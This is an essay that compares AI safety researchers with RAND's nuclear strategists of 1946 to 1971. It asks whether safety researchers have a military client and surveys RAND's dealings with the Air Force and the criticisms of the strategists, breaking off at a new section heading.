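# Whether AI safety researchers have a military client: the comparison with RAND's nuclear strategists

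## What a client is, and the claim that AI safety researchers have none

The RAND Corporation is an American research organisation created to keep scientists working on military problems after the Second World War. According to RAND's *Our History*, the US Army Air Forces, the forerunner of the Air Force, set it up in 1946 as Project RAND, under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company. It left Douglas in 1948 to become an independent nonprofit. The historian Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, calls it an almost "pure Cold War" institution, funded largely by the Air Force until 1962.

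People at RAND worked on satellites, titanium, computing and the Soviet economy, but outsiders remember a smaller group of nuclear strategists who worked there or close by, among them Bernard Brodie, Albert Wohlstetter, Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling. They were civilians of a type that came to be called the defense intellectual, someone who makes a career of analysing military strategy, usually with government money. Nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so experience was little help. The strategists relied on argument, game theory and systems analysis, RAND's method of comparing whole military systems by cost and effect under stated assumptions. Much of the vocabulary of nuclear strategy comes from this work. Second-strike capability, for instance, is the ability to hit back after absorbing a surprise attack, and crisis stability holds when neither side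 has a reason to shoot first in a tense moment. Hounshell warns against taking the strategists for the whole of RAND, and writes that knowing it only by Wohlstetter's famous study of bomber bases is like knowing an elephant by its tail. The comparison with AI safety researchers concerns only the strategists.

AI safety research here means work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It includes alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend), testing models for dangerous abilities, and policy work on the same risks. Some researchers work for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies that build the most capable general models. Others work in universities, nonprofits and government institutes.

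"AI safety" has no settled meaning. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, counts at least four: alignment, the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, the engineering of robust and reliable systems, and the design of institutions to govern frontier AI. An engineer who makes a drone's target recognition more reliable is doing AI safety in the robustness sense, and may well be funded by an air force. If such engineers count, the claim that AI safety researchers have no military client is false, even if it is true of the people it is meant to describe. Under a narrower definition that excludes them, the claim is at least an open question.

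### The claim in steps

Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, uses RAND as a model. He proposes an institution of about fourteen resident scholars, on roughly $12 million a year, to supply AI governance with the kind of concepts that RAND supplied to nuclear strategy. Others use the same history as a warning: clever people with a sense of mission have thought about catastrophe before, and they made mistakes. One reply to the warning is that the strategists had a customer with bombers and that AI safety researchers have nothing of the kind. Set out in steps, the reply runs:

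1. Some criticisms of RAND's nuclear strategists rest on the fact that they served the armed service that would have fought the war they studied.
2. AI safety researchers serve no such body.
3. Those criticisms therefore do not carry over to AI safety researchers.

This argument is a reconstruction. Nobody appears to have made it in print in this form, though published comparisons raise related points. Wallsten criticizes RAND for assuming that people behave rationally, for having great influence without democratic oversight, and for producing theories far tidier than the accident-prone handling of actual weapons. He comes closest to the question of the client when he cites work on how federal funding weakened RAND's model over time, but he does not ask what followed from having the Air Force in particular as the customer. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed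 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI and sorted them into four problem areas: the early development of transformative technologies, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. None of these categories covers the analysts' relation to whoever commissions them. Hatz does report that researchers often mention that private industry dominates AI whereas states controlled early nuclear technology, but that difference concerns who builds the technology rather than whom the analysts serve.

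The argument is valid only if we add the premise that a criticism which rests on some fact applies only where that fact holds, or where something else has the same effect. The last clause causes difficulty for some criticisms. Suppose the complaint is that RAND's analysts leaned towards conclusions the Air Force would like because it was their customer. Any customer with enough power over the analysts might have had the same effect, and a company that employs safety researchers might have it too. The criticism then fails as originally worded, but it can be restated with the company in place of the Air Force. Now suppose the complaint is that the analysts made one service's plans for nuclear war more workable. Only a body that plans wars can take the Air Force's place in that complaint, so the second premise, if true, blocks it altogether.

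The criticisms can be roughly sorted by whether they would still make sense without the Air Force, and many would. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from a centre for security studies at Stanford, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack will bring back the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. People can think that way, or assume that adversaries behave rationally, without having a client. So even if the argument that AI safety researchers have no client is sound, it answers only the criticisms that depend on having one. It does not show that the comparison with RAND has no force.

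The second premise is also unclear about which researchers it covers. "AI safety researchers" might mean all of them, most of them or the typical one, and a single researcher with military orders would refute the claim about all of them but barely affect the other two. The premise also needs a date, since it could have been true in 2012 and false by 2026. Military interest in the subject doesn't settle whether the premise is true. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that the evaluation of large AI models for national-security use is heading for a race to the bottom, and argues that these models must meet established risk thresholds, as other defense systems must. This argument about methods and standards could be right even if the premise is true, because the military can use an evaluation method without anyone having hired its inventor.

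### Clients, funders, employers, regulators and audiences

Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, described the client's role in a 2023 ChinaTalk interview, *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*. The sponsor pays, he said, and "they own the question. We own the results." RAND often tells a sponsor that it has asked the wrong question, and Matheny estimated that RAND persuades the sponsor to adopt a better framing perhaps a third of the time. The sponsor still makes the final decision about what the study covers.

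The Air Force was a client in this sense. Hounshell quotes the contract, which describes Project RAND as a programme to give the Air Force "independent objective analyses". This wording shows that an organisation can refuse all direction on its conclusions and still work on someone else's questions. So the fact that nobody dictates a researcher's findings does not show that the researcher has no client.

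A funder pays for research without setting its question. A modern example is RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which studies the international effects of artificial general intelligence, broadly AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. According to the funding note in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), RAND began the initiative independently and funds it from operating income and philanthropic gifts. The donors and recommenders include Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, and RAND says donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. The line between funder and client can blur, because a donor who supports one research programme and passes over another has some say in which questions get asked, even without commenting on drafts.

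The employer is whoever hires the analysts and gives them a desk. From 1946 to 1948 that was Douglas Aircraft, while the Air Force was the client, and the two did not want the same things. Hounshell records that by 1948 Douglas's managers thought the arrangement was hurting their chances of selling aircraft to the Air Force, because a manufacturer with the Air Force's own think tank inside it had an obvious conflict of interest. That is part of why RAND left. (Wallsten writes that RAND was freestanding from the start. For its first two years it was a division of an aircraft company.)

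Regulators are different again. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which some of the works in Hatz's review treat as a possible model for AI oversight, can require a plant's operator to show that the plant is safe. The operator produces the analysis because it must, and the commission judges the analysis but does not use it to run a plant.

The audience, finally, can be anyone. Wallsten argues that RAND's strategic frameworks proved useful to both sides of the Cold War, though they came from only one. If so, the Soviet Union was part of RAND's audience but not its client.

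### Five tests for finding a client

One organisation can hold several of these positions at once, and its formal title often doesn't show which ones. Five questions help to tell them apart. They were written for this reference and are not an established method.

1. Who pays for the work?
2. Who sets the questions?
3. Who controls the secret information that the work needs?
4. Who acts on the answers in military operations?
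5. Who can punish unwelcome answers?

Payment is the easiest of these to establish and proves the least, as RAND's philanthropic donors show. An agency that sets an analyst's questions also tends to share its secrets, at least in American government practice. Under the US procurement rule on *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, which are privately run research bodies with a long-term government sponsor, such a centre carries out tasks "integral to the mission and operation of the sponsoring agency". In return, it gets access to sensitive data beyond what an ordinary contractor would see. This access makes better work possible, but it also makes the analyst hard to separate from the agency, since much of what the analyst knows how to do requires material that only the agency can provide.

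In AI, the secrets are often held by companies, because they have the unreleased models. Wallsten's proposed institution would work without access to proprietary models, partly so it doesn't have to rely on corporate goodwill. That is a sensible way to avoid one kind of client, but people whose job is to test those models need access to them.

A client can punish by ending a contract, an employer by dismissing someone, and a government by withdrawing a security clearance, which is permission to see secret material. Paying the bills does not automatically confer this power. According to Hounshell, the Air Force had become so dependent on RAND by the early 1960s that its civilian head tried to rein RAND in and failed.

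The fourth question distinguishes a war-fighting client from other clients. A war-fighting client, or operational client, is a body that commissions analysis and also commands the forces that would act on it. The other four questions are not specifically military. A frontier AI company pays its safety researchers, has a large say in what they study, controls access to its models and can fire the researchers, so it could score on all four without having any military forces. The first premise of the argument depends on the tie between study and operation. Systems analysis grew out of operations research, which had this tie built in. The National Research Council's *What Is Operations Research?*, a report by a committee that included RAND's Franklin Collbohm, gives one definition of the field as a scientific method for giving executives a quantitative basis for decisions. When the executive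 is an air force, the decisions are about where to put bombers and how to use them. RAND helped the Air Force work out how its bombers could survive a surprise Soviet attack and then respond. The Air Force would have flown that response itself, and it had a stake in RAND's answer because the answer affected its own aircraft.

The fourth test is not enough on its own, however. A general who changes a plan because of a published paper has acted on the answer without asking for it, and is still part of the audience. The general's service becomes a client when it also sets the question. The Office of Net Assessment, a Pentagon office for long-range strategic assessment, is a harder case. Matheny mentions it as a source of some of RAND's most open-ended work. The office commanded no forces, though it belonged to the department that commanded all of them. Whether it counts as a client depends on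 whether the answers went on to people who gave orders, which can't be determined from an organisation chart.

### From the company to the researcher

These questions apply to people as well as to organisations, and the answers can differ. A company may sell an AI model to a defense ministry while its safety researchers, who have no clearance and work on no military questions, continue to study, for example, how models deceive their testers. The researchers then work for a company with a military client but don't have one themselves. Military revenue may still help to pay their salaries, and managers may become less keen on research that embarrasses the customer. But this is a weaker relation than RAND's analysts had with the Air Force, and showing that a company has a military client is not enough to show that its safety researchers have one.

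Several kinds of evidence would show that safety researchers have a military client. Contract papers might assign tasks to safety staff by role, or time sheets might show their hours charged to the contract. A military office might have supplied a research question. Researchers might hold clearances and write reports that their colleagues cannot read. The strongest evidence would be a record of a commander who began, changed or called off an operation because of what a safety researcher found, or of a researcher who lost access or a job over a finding that the military disliked. Neither a press release about a partnership nor a general's visit to the office shows any of this.

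At OpenAI, the link between a company's military customer and its safety researchers is at least partly visible. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) reported on a deal that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced on February 27 of that year. The deal gave the company a military customer, but it doesn't by itself show whether the researchers have one. The next day the company published its own account, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name. In it, the company promised that engineers would work alongside the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop", who would also help improve the systems over time.

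That sentence links the department to the company's safety staff as well as its sales office, though it describes a plan and not what anyone did. It doesn't specify what the researchers are in the loop to do, which is the most important question. OpenAI says that it keeps full discretion over the safeguards around its models. A researcher who checks that those safeguards hold is doing quality control for the supplier and answering the supplier's questions. But if the department asks the same researcher whether a model is reliable enough for a particular operation, and a commander decides whether to proceed based on the answer, the researcher has a war-fighting client in the full sense.

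## How RAND worked for the Air Force, 1946 to 1962

When the Second World War ended, General Henry "Hap" Arnold, commander of the US Army Air Forces, had $30 million of research money left. He feared that the scientists who had helped him would return to universities and industry, and he wanted some of them to keep working on the next war. According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, he split the money into three packages for studies of intercontinental warfare. Over lunch at an air base near San Francisco, he pledged one of them to the Douglas Aircraft Company. It was worth $10 million, enough to run a new group for a few years without pressure for quick results. Arnold had already ruled out a university, because the work needed classified information, and a government office, because civil-service pay was too low. He expected conflicts of interest at any company, but he trusted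 Donald Douglas, an old hunting and fishing friend whose daughter had married Arnold's son.

Frank Collbohm, a Douglas engineer who had helped plan the B-29 bombing campaigns, offered to lead the project until he could find a director, but ended up running RAND for about twenty years.

When RAND left Douglas in 1948, it needed its own capital. According to Hounshell, the Ford Foundation gave it a large interest-free loan and backed its credit with commercial lenders, and RAND soon put up its own building in Santa Monica. Leaving Douglas also freed the researchers from a product-centered company culture that had made them uncomfortable, but the Air Force was still their customer.

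Air Force Regulation 20-9, which set out Project RAND's job, also used the phrase "independent objective analyses". RAND quoted the regulation in an address of about 1955 and explained how it read the terms. The project was to study air warfare and recommend "preferred methods, techniques, and instrumentalities" to the Air Force. The office of General Curtis LeMay, who was then in charge of Air Force research, had written that wording in 1946. RAND and the Air Force both took "preferred" in the economist's sense, meaning that a method did a given job at the lowest cost or did the most with a given budget. The regulation covered strategies and tactics as well as equipment, so the analysts could question how the Air Force meant to fight. But their subject was air warfare, and their stated purpose was to help the Air Force plan.

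### Who paid and who chose the topics

RAND had other funders besides the Air Force. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that controlled nuclear weapons research, became the main funder of RAND's nuclear physics department in the 1950s. RAND also paid for some private research, largely from what it earned on government contracts. When Collbohm announced his retirement in 1966, Time reported that he had put 95 percent of RAND's brainpower into military research. That figure covers work for every military sponsor, so the Air Force's share was probably lower.

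In the first half of 1949, RAND spent most of the Air Force's money on engineering and science. According to Hounshell, the missiles department received 29 percent of the research budget, electronics a fifth, aircraft 13 percent, mathematics 12 percent and nuclear physics 9 percent. Only 17 percent went to social science (11 percent), which was Bernard Brodie's department, and economics (6 percent), which was Charles Hitch's.

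Formally, RAND had considerable control over its topics. RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a volume of essays for the project's fiftieth anniversary, lists as a founding principle that RAND should choose its own subjects as far as possible. Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World* adds that RAND could start its own research and turn down Air Force proposals that didn't suit its staff.

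According to the 1955 address, the Air Force had set up a Military Advisory Group for RAND the year before, whose members included the Air Force's directors of plans, of intelligence, and of research and development. The group met RAND twice a year to discuss the research programme. The Air Force also asked the main agencies of its headquarters staff to send in long-range problems for RAND to study, and most of these were already in RAND's programme. RAND offered this overlap as evidence that it understood its customer's needs. It might equally mean that the analysts and officers had come to think alike after nearly ten years of daily contact, in which case it matters less who chose the topics.

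RAND's right to refuse work also had limits. When the Air Force asked for research on logistics, RAND replied that it had almost no competence in the field and recommended that someone else do it. The Air Force then gave "such compelling arguments that we were forced to reconsider", and RAND set up a logistics programme. Before long, the command in charge of supplies was asking RAND to expand into maintenance faster than RAND had planned.

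RAND also began some studies on its own initiative. In 1951 the physicist Ernst Plesset learned through friends at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory that a hydrogen bomb looked feasible. He proposed to Collbohm that a few analysts work out its effects, so that RAND could brief the government as soon as Los Alamos made its announcement. American Heritage describes how Plesset, Hitch, Brodie and the missile engineer James Lipp laid circles of blast damage over maps. They found that 55 bombs of twenty megatons each would wipe out the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. Lipp dropped out after three weeks, and the others briefed officials up to the secretaries of defense and state. They hardly discussed whether the United States should build the weapon, because they all assumed it had to do so before the Soviet Union did.

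The Air Force hadn't assigned this study, but Plesset couldn't have done it without the Air Force's help. The Atomic Energy Commission refused RAND's analysts the special clearances they needed to work on atomic weapons until July 1947, when it gave in to pressure from LeMay.

### Paxson's cheap bombers

RAND's early leaders hoped to build a complete science of warfare. John Williams, who headed the mathematics department, reasoned in 1947 that scientific methods had worked on small parts of the last war and might work on war as a whole. Edwin Paxson, another mathematician, led the first large attempt, a study of how the Air Force should bomb the Soviet Union. His team used colleagues' work on targets, morale, aircraft design and future weapons, and made calculations for more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. They finished soon after the United States discovered in 1949 that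 the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

Paxson ranked the combinations by a single measure, the most damage for the least money in a campaign of one strike. By that measure, the best force was a very large number of inexpensive, mass-produced bombers, much like those of the Second World War, carrying atomic bombs. Almost all the Air Force's senior officers were pilots, and they had hoped RAND would recommend an aircraft far more advanced than anything then flying. Hounshell quotes the historian Fred Kaplan, who wrote that they "hated the study".

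They had reasons to object to the study beyond their own preferences in aircraft. Hounshell, drawing on David Jardini's 1996 dissertation about RAND, calls the study a debacle. Its assumptions were badly flawed, and it ignored the fact that the United States had very little material for making atomic bombs. That omission greatly affects the result. A commander with plenty of bombs can send several cheap aircraft at each target and accept that some won't arrive. But each aircraft shot down also means a lost bomb, so when bombs are scarce, a more expensive bomber that gets through may be the better buy.

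RAND's staff called the underlying difficulty the specification problem. A computer could find the best of 400,000 options only after somebody had defined "best", and nobody could define it convincingly for something as large and uncertain as a nuclear war. RAND's next big study, on defending the United States against air attack, had the same problem. James Digby, a RAND analyst of the time, credits the study in the anniversary volume with foreshadowing weapons that the services later built. Hounshell counts it as a second failure because it produced no workable overall method. Around 1951 RAND gave up on a general theory and turned to narrower problems, an approach that Hitch called "suboptimization".

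The Air Force's dislike of the results helped bring this change about. Hounshell writes that the negative response to the two studies allowed Hitch and his colleagues to pull back to more manageable questions. A customer's displeasure can evidently redirect research without anyone giving an order. But it is hard to say how much of this change came from displeasure and how much from the studies' faults, which would have embarrassed RAND with any customer. RAND also kept its contract even though Paxson's team had told an air force run by pilots to buy old-fashioned aircraft.

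### Wohlstetter and the bomber bases

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help it choose sites for new overseas bomber bases. The first jet bombers had a short range, so many had to take off from places fairly close to the Soviet Union. Carl Builder, another contributor to the anniversary volume, explains that Air Force planners assumed they would get enough warning of a Soviet attack to send their own bombers off first. They wanted a set of bases, and an assignment of bombers to them, that would make such a strike as effective as possible.

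Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician by training, led the study and changed its question to how the bombers could survive a Soviet first strike and then retaliate. This altered the value of nearly everything in the comparison. A base near the Soviet Union shortens the flight to the target, which is an advantage if the bombers leave first, but it also leaves less warning time if the Soviet Union attacks first, which is a serious disadvantage.

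The team found that after a surprise nuclear attack the Air Force couldn't be sure of getting any of its bombers into action. According to Builder's summary, the team advised the Air Force to base bombers farther back or at home, protect the essential facilities at its bases, abandon or harden many of its overseas bases, and rely more on long-range aircraft and on tankers that could refuel them in the air.

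Many officers disliked these conclusions. Wohlstetter's team had prepared for resistance by visiting bomber bases, learning in detail how they worked, and bringing in experts to design protection for the aircraft. *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove* (Szalai 2014), a doctoral thesis on how RAND's ideas won acceptance, follows the briefings from an ad hoc committee of the Air Force's own experts to the Air Force Council. Builder says that the researchers pressed their case aggressively and that this made them no friends among their opponents.

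The sources disagree about how much the bases study influenced the Air Force. Hounshell says that, of all RAND's systems studies up to 1962, it probably had the biggest impact on Air Force policy. Time reported that a RAND warning about the bases led the Pentagon to abandon them, saving $1 billion a year. But Digby, who was there, writes that the Air Force resisted the recommendations at first and heeded them later, around 1960, when Wohlstetter's colleague Harry Rowen argued for moving the Atlas missile from an above-ground launcher into a protected underground silo. These accounts are compatible if the Air Force accepted the idea of vulnerability well before it acted on all the advice. Szalai similarly distinguishes between an idea that seems obviously sensible and a policy that someone carries out.

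Accounts also differ on why the idea caught on. Digby gives much of the credit to the many detailed technical studies behind it. Szalai argues that RAND's ideas about nuclear war lasted mainly because they fitted "scientific" and "rational" storylines, and less because they matched reality. Both could be right, because detailed calculations may impress even officers who can't check them.

The basing study is the best evidence that RAND was independent. The analysts replaced the Air Force's question with their own, gave an unwelcome answer, and argued for it inside Air Force headquarters. They could do so because the Air Force had let them see its bases and plans. But their new question was still about how the Air Force should prepare for nuclear war, and only the Air Force and the officials above it could carry out the recommendations.

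### Ellsberg and the missile gap

By the late 1950s, the surprise attack people feared was a missile attack. Daniel Ellsberg, who later became famous for leaking secret government documents, was a young economist when he spent the summer of 1958 at RAND. He joined its permanent staff the next year and described his years there in a memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*. The essay *Are you really in a race?*, written for people who work on AI risk, quotes the memoir at length.

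Ellsberg arrived at RAND during what he calls the high point of secret predictions of a "missile gap", an overwhelming Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles. He writes that the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred of these missiles, possibly as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, with thousands to follow. A force of several hundred could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. In 1961 he received a new intelligence estimate. By his account, it put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. He concluded that the estimate invalidated nearly all the classified analyses he had read and worked on for years.

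Each secret study built on the last, which was part of the trouble. Ellsberg spent his first summer at RAND working seventy-hour weeks and reading classified analyses late into the night. All of them assumed the Soviet build-up was happening, so the more he read, the better supported that assumption seemed. He and another young economist, Alain Enthoven, didn't join RAND's generous pension plan, because neither expected to live long enough to collect.

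Secrecy also cut the analysts off from outsiders who might have corrected them. Ellsberg recalls "the burden of believing we knew more about the dangers ahead" than generals, Congress or even the president. When his former faculty adviser at Harvard told him he was selling out for a high salary, Ellsberg answered that after what he had learned at RAND he would gladly work there without pay. The adviser couldn't dispute what Ellsberg had learned because Ellsberg wasn't allowed to tell him. Even at dinner parties, the men stayed at the table to discuss secrets after their wives, who had no clearances, had gone into the next room.

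The correction was also secret, classified above Top Secret. The Soviet leadership learned that Washington knew the truth from an October 1961 speech by Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense. Ellsberg had influenced the speech. By then the gap had already influenced American politics. Hounshell, who calls the gap "trumped-up", writes that RAND's research and several of its researchers helped to shape John F. Kennedy's position on defense in the 1960 election campaign.

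The figure of four missiles comes from Ellsberg, who wrote his account long afterwards, when he had spent decades campaigning against the weapons he once helped to plan for. His evidence is strongest on what it felt like to believe in the missile gap. It doesn't show that the Air Force gave RAND false numbers, and he describes the analysts as entirely sincere. Access to secrets didn't always make RAND credulous. A former research director told Hounshell that RAND's work on the Soviet economy served as a check on the CIA's estimates. But while RAND's economists could build their own series of Soviet prices and output, its analysts couldn't count Soviet missiles themselves. They depended on agencies with secret sources, including their main customer, the Air Force, which stood to gain bombers and missiles if the threat was large.

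### Congress and the book about surrender

RAND published some of its work openly, with the Air Force's encouragement. By about 1955 it had published sixteen books under its contract, mostly on Soviet affairs, economics and mathematics. *Strategic Surrender*, a 1958 book by the RAND sociologist Paul Kecskemeti, caused an uproar. It examined how France, Italy, Germany and Japan surrendered in the Second World War. Kecskemeti treated surrender as a kind of bargain, in which the loser gives up its remaining power to resist in return for something, and he criticised the Allies' insistence on unconditional surrender.

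That August, press reports about Kecskemeti's book claimed that the Pentagon was paying people to study how the United States might surrender, though the book contained no such study. The Senate voted 88 to 2 to forbid the use of federal money for such studies, and the ban became law.

This quarrel began in Congress, which voted the Air Force's budget, and the Air Force does not seem to have started it. It concerned a work of history that anyone could buy. An analyst with a government client therefore also had to worry about whoever funded the client, who might react to a headline.

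### The 1962 ultimatum

The Air Force had several ways to manage RAND short of cancelling the contract. In the early 1950s it reorganised its research under a new command and a new deputy chief of staff, partly to get more control over its scientists, and RAND's formal recommendations went through that deputy's office. In the late 1950s, when official thinking concentrated on all-out war between the superpowers, a RAND team studied limited nuclear war through an imagined conflict in Iran. The Air Staff delayed the results but eventually released them. Another team, which had questioned NATO's strategy, waited in Paris for a week before the alliance's supreme commander in Europe reluctantly let it present its findings.

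RAND's own managers also restrained its researchers. Builder describes innovators who had to get past sceptical colleagues and nervous managers before they could argue with the Air Force. In 1958 the physicist Herman Kahn implied in the preface to a paper on shelters that one of RAND's managers was unhappy to see the paper circulate outside the Air Force.

The relationship changed when some of the analysts went to work for Robert McNamara, a former president of Ford who became secretary of defense in 1961. Just before taking office he had closely read *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, by Hitch and his RAND colleague Roland McKean. He made Hitch the Pentagon's comptroller and brought in Enthoven, Rowen and others from RAND. These analysts, whom the Air Force had helped to train, installed budgeting methods that the Air Force had paid RAND to develop and then rejected. The secretary's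 office could use these methods to examine any request from the services, including the Air Force's requests for aircraft.

Congress was meanwhile pressing the Air Force to spend less on outside consultants, and nonprofit contractors had become a subject of public argument. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’—Who’s Got a Better Way?* (1961) defended them as combining high managerial skill with objectivity. Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert tried to comply with Congress by reining in RAND, and in April 1962 his deputy, Max Golden, met Collbohm to seek a compromise.

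Collbohm offered none. According to Golden's memorandum to Zuckert, Collbohm said that the only alternative to giving RAND what it wanted was to close it down. Golden replied, with some bitterness, that the Air Force could not allow itself the "callous luxury of jeopardizing the national interest". He accepted the old terms "with a gun at our head".

By then, the Air Force and RAND depended on each other. Collbohm threatened to shut RAND down, and by Golden's account he did not threaten to take it to another customer. The threat worked because the Air Force believed that losing RAND would hurt it more than it would bother Collbohm. The wording of the threat comes from the losing side's memorandum, and Golden had reason to make Collbohm sound unreasonable.

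RAND's victory did not last long. Hounshell, again using Jardini's research, describes how McNamara's office paid for more and more RAND work that was often at odds with the Air Force. This alienated the Air Force, which began developing its own systems analysis, largely independent of RAND. In 1966 RAND decided to expand into domestic social policy. By then it was also heavily involved in research on Vietnam, which drew different critics.

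RAND analysts kept moving into government long after McNamara's first recruits. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2015) traces Andrew Marshall's career from RAND in 1949. He became head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in 1973.

### A RAND analyst of about 1955

An economist working with Wohlstetter in 1955 drew a salary from RAND, which got most of its money from the Air Force. The economist probably felt this dependence on the Air Force less than a consultant on a short contract would have, because the Air Force was funding a continuing programme and RAND decided how to staff each study.

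RAND's economists and the Air Force shared control of the research agenda, within limits set by the Air Force. A team could redefine a problem, as Wohlstetter's did, or propose one that nobody had asked about, as Plesset's did. But the contract was about air warfare, a group of senior officers reviewed the programme twice a year, and the logistics case shows that a firm Air Force request was hard to turn down.

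Access to secrets was much more one-sided. The economist needed Air Force information about bases, war plans and Soviet forces, and a colleague in nuclear physics also needed information from the Atomic Energy Commission. Losing a clearance could put a career at risk. The mathematician Richard Bellman had serious trouble keeping his clearance in the 1950s, and some of his colleagues shunned him until he resolved it.

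The Air Force would also have acted on RAND's answers in war, so by this test it was plainly a war-fighting client. RAND sent its formal recommendations to the Air Staff, which passed them to whichever agency could carry them out, and RAND employees worked alongside Air Force units in Japan, Korea and Europe. If war had come, the bombers in the economist's tables would have had to take off from the bases listed there.

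The Air Force could punish RAND by delaying a report, ignoring it, or, in principle, ending the contract. American Heritage says that RAND's people had access to military secrets but no officers giving them direct orders, and the Paxson and basing studies show that a team could badly annoy the Air Force and keep working. An economist at RAND had more to fear from a cautious manager or the loss of a clearance than from an angry general.

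Other researchers at RAND had looser ties to the Air Force. Bellman wrote about 250 papers there up to 1962, most of them published in open journals. The Air Force paid for much of this mathematics and found uses for it, but commanders did not wait for his results before deciding where to base bombers.

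## What critics blamed on the military client, 1961 to 1971

Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) made the nuclear strategists famous, and critics attacked them for the next decade. Some objected to how the strategists reasoned, and some to whom they worked for. These objections need to be considered separately, even though many critics made both because they thought bad reasoning was what the military was paying for.

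### Bad reasoning

The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett helped invent the wartime research that RAND's methods came from. American Heritage describes his work in 1941 for Britain's coastal command, whose aircraft were damaging few German submarines. Officers assumed that a submarine would sight an aircraft two minutes before the attack and dive a hundred feet in that time, so they set their depth charges to explode at a hundred feet. Blackett and his colleagues learned from combat records that the assumption was true on average but led to the wrong setting. A pilot couldn't tell where a submarine had gone once it was that deep, and would almost certainly miss. He had a real chance only against submarines caught by surprise, which were about 25 feet down. The command changed the setting to 25 feet, and captured crews thought the British had a powerful new explosive.

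In *Encounter* in April 1961, Blackett argued that the nuclear strategists had borrowed the prestige of operational research without having the facts that made it work. His own wartime operational research had relied on records of many attacks, but nobody had records of a nuclear campaign.

Blackett also thought the nuclear balance was safer than RAND's strategists did. The Spectator's *Trigger Fingers* (1961) welcomed his essay and agreed that "the deterrents, on both sides, really deter". Albert Wohlstetter had already attacked this belief in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written in 1958, where he named Blackett and Winston Churchill among the eminent people who held it. Wohlstetter argued that deterrence had stringent requirements and was not automatic. Either man could have been right, regardless of who was paying RAND.

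In *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* (1964), the political scientist Philip Green examined the strategists' methods one by one. He was hardest on a 1958 RAND report on civil defense, on which Kahn had based much of his book. According to Green, Kahn estimated that a "likely" attack would kill anywhere from 2 million to 90 million people and gave readers no reason to prefer one figure. Kahn was confident that a large country could cope with radioactivity, physical destruction or heavy casualties if each came alone, but he admitted that his team had not studied how they would interact. Because a war would bring all three together, Green thought this admission undermined almost all of the study.

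RAND paid for that report, the study critics liked least, out of its own funds, as the foreword states. It is therefore poor evidence of how Air Force money affected RAND's analysts, although RAND had earned most of its own funds on government contracts.

In *The Responsibility of Intellectuals* (1967), Noam Chomsky, a linguist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), questioned Kahn's numbers. Kahn had written that civil defense spending should probably stay below $5 billion a year to avoid provoking the Soviet Union. Chomsky asked why the limit wasn't $50 billion, or five dollars. He also parodied Kahn's claim that no sane Soviet leader would throw everything into a surprise attack on targets such as cities. In the parody, American leaders think as Kahn does, and Kahn would rather see everyone communist than everyone dead. The United States would therefore not answer such an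 attack, because answering would leave everyone dead, so the Soviet Union should attack at once. Chomsky called his own argument nonsense, but it does show that nobody can predict what a rational opponent will do without also specifying what the opponent wants and what it expects the other side to do.

Thomas Schelling tried to fill that gap with experiments. He had pairs of people divide $100 into two shares without talking. If their divisions matched, they kept the money, and otherwise they got nothing. Most split it evenly. Schelling reasoned that enemies might likewise settle on an obvious limit in war, such as using no nuclear weapons, without negotiating it. Green objected that the volunteers shared a culture and had no quarrel with one another. When the psychologist Morton Deutsch ran similar experiments and made his volunteers hostile, he tentatively reached the opposite conclusion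 from Schelling.

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist, knew game theory well. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books could hardly imagine a gentler or more persuasive introduction to it than his. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) he argued that strategic thinking and conscience are incompatible. A chess player who came to see the pieces as living souls, with more in common with each other than with the players, would stop caring who won. Rapoport was objecting to a way of thinking that a professor without a military contract could share.

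Green later discussed a RAND study of urban transport in *Science, Government, and the Case of RAND* (1968). The study comes close to an experiment on the military client's influence, because the Ford Foundation had largely paid for it. The analysts compared cars with trains and mostly preferred cars, but they left out air travel, which was already a heavy burden on the crowded northeastern states. Green thought high-speed trains, unlike cars, could compete with aircraft between cities. He blamed the "spurious value-neutrality" of systems analysis more than the people using it. If he was right, a different client would not have fixed the problem.

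Wohlstetter replied to the scientists among his critics in 1963. Green quotes his complaint about those who had spoken on nuclear war at the early Pugwash conferences, where researchers from East and West met to discuss disarmament. To his knowledge, none of them "had done any empirical study of military operations likely in a nuclear war". Green retorted that computers made Kahn's work no more empirical than the opinions of Bertrand Russell. Wohlstetter could cite his own team's work, which included inspecting real bomber bases. Kahn's work was a good example for Green, because his team studied recovery from nuclear war and had no actual case to inspect. Wohlstetter plainly cared whether work was empirical. In *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design* (1968), he recalled leaving mathematical logic determined not to write about method, for fear that he would never learn any social science.

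### Reasons for weapons already wanted

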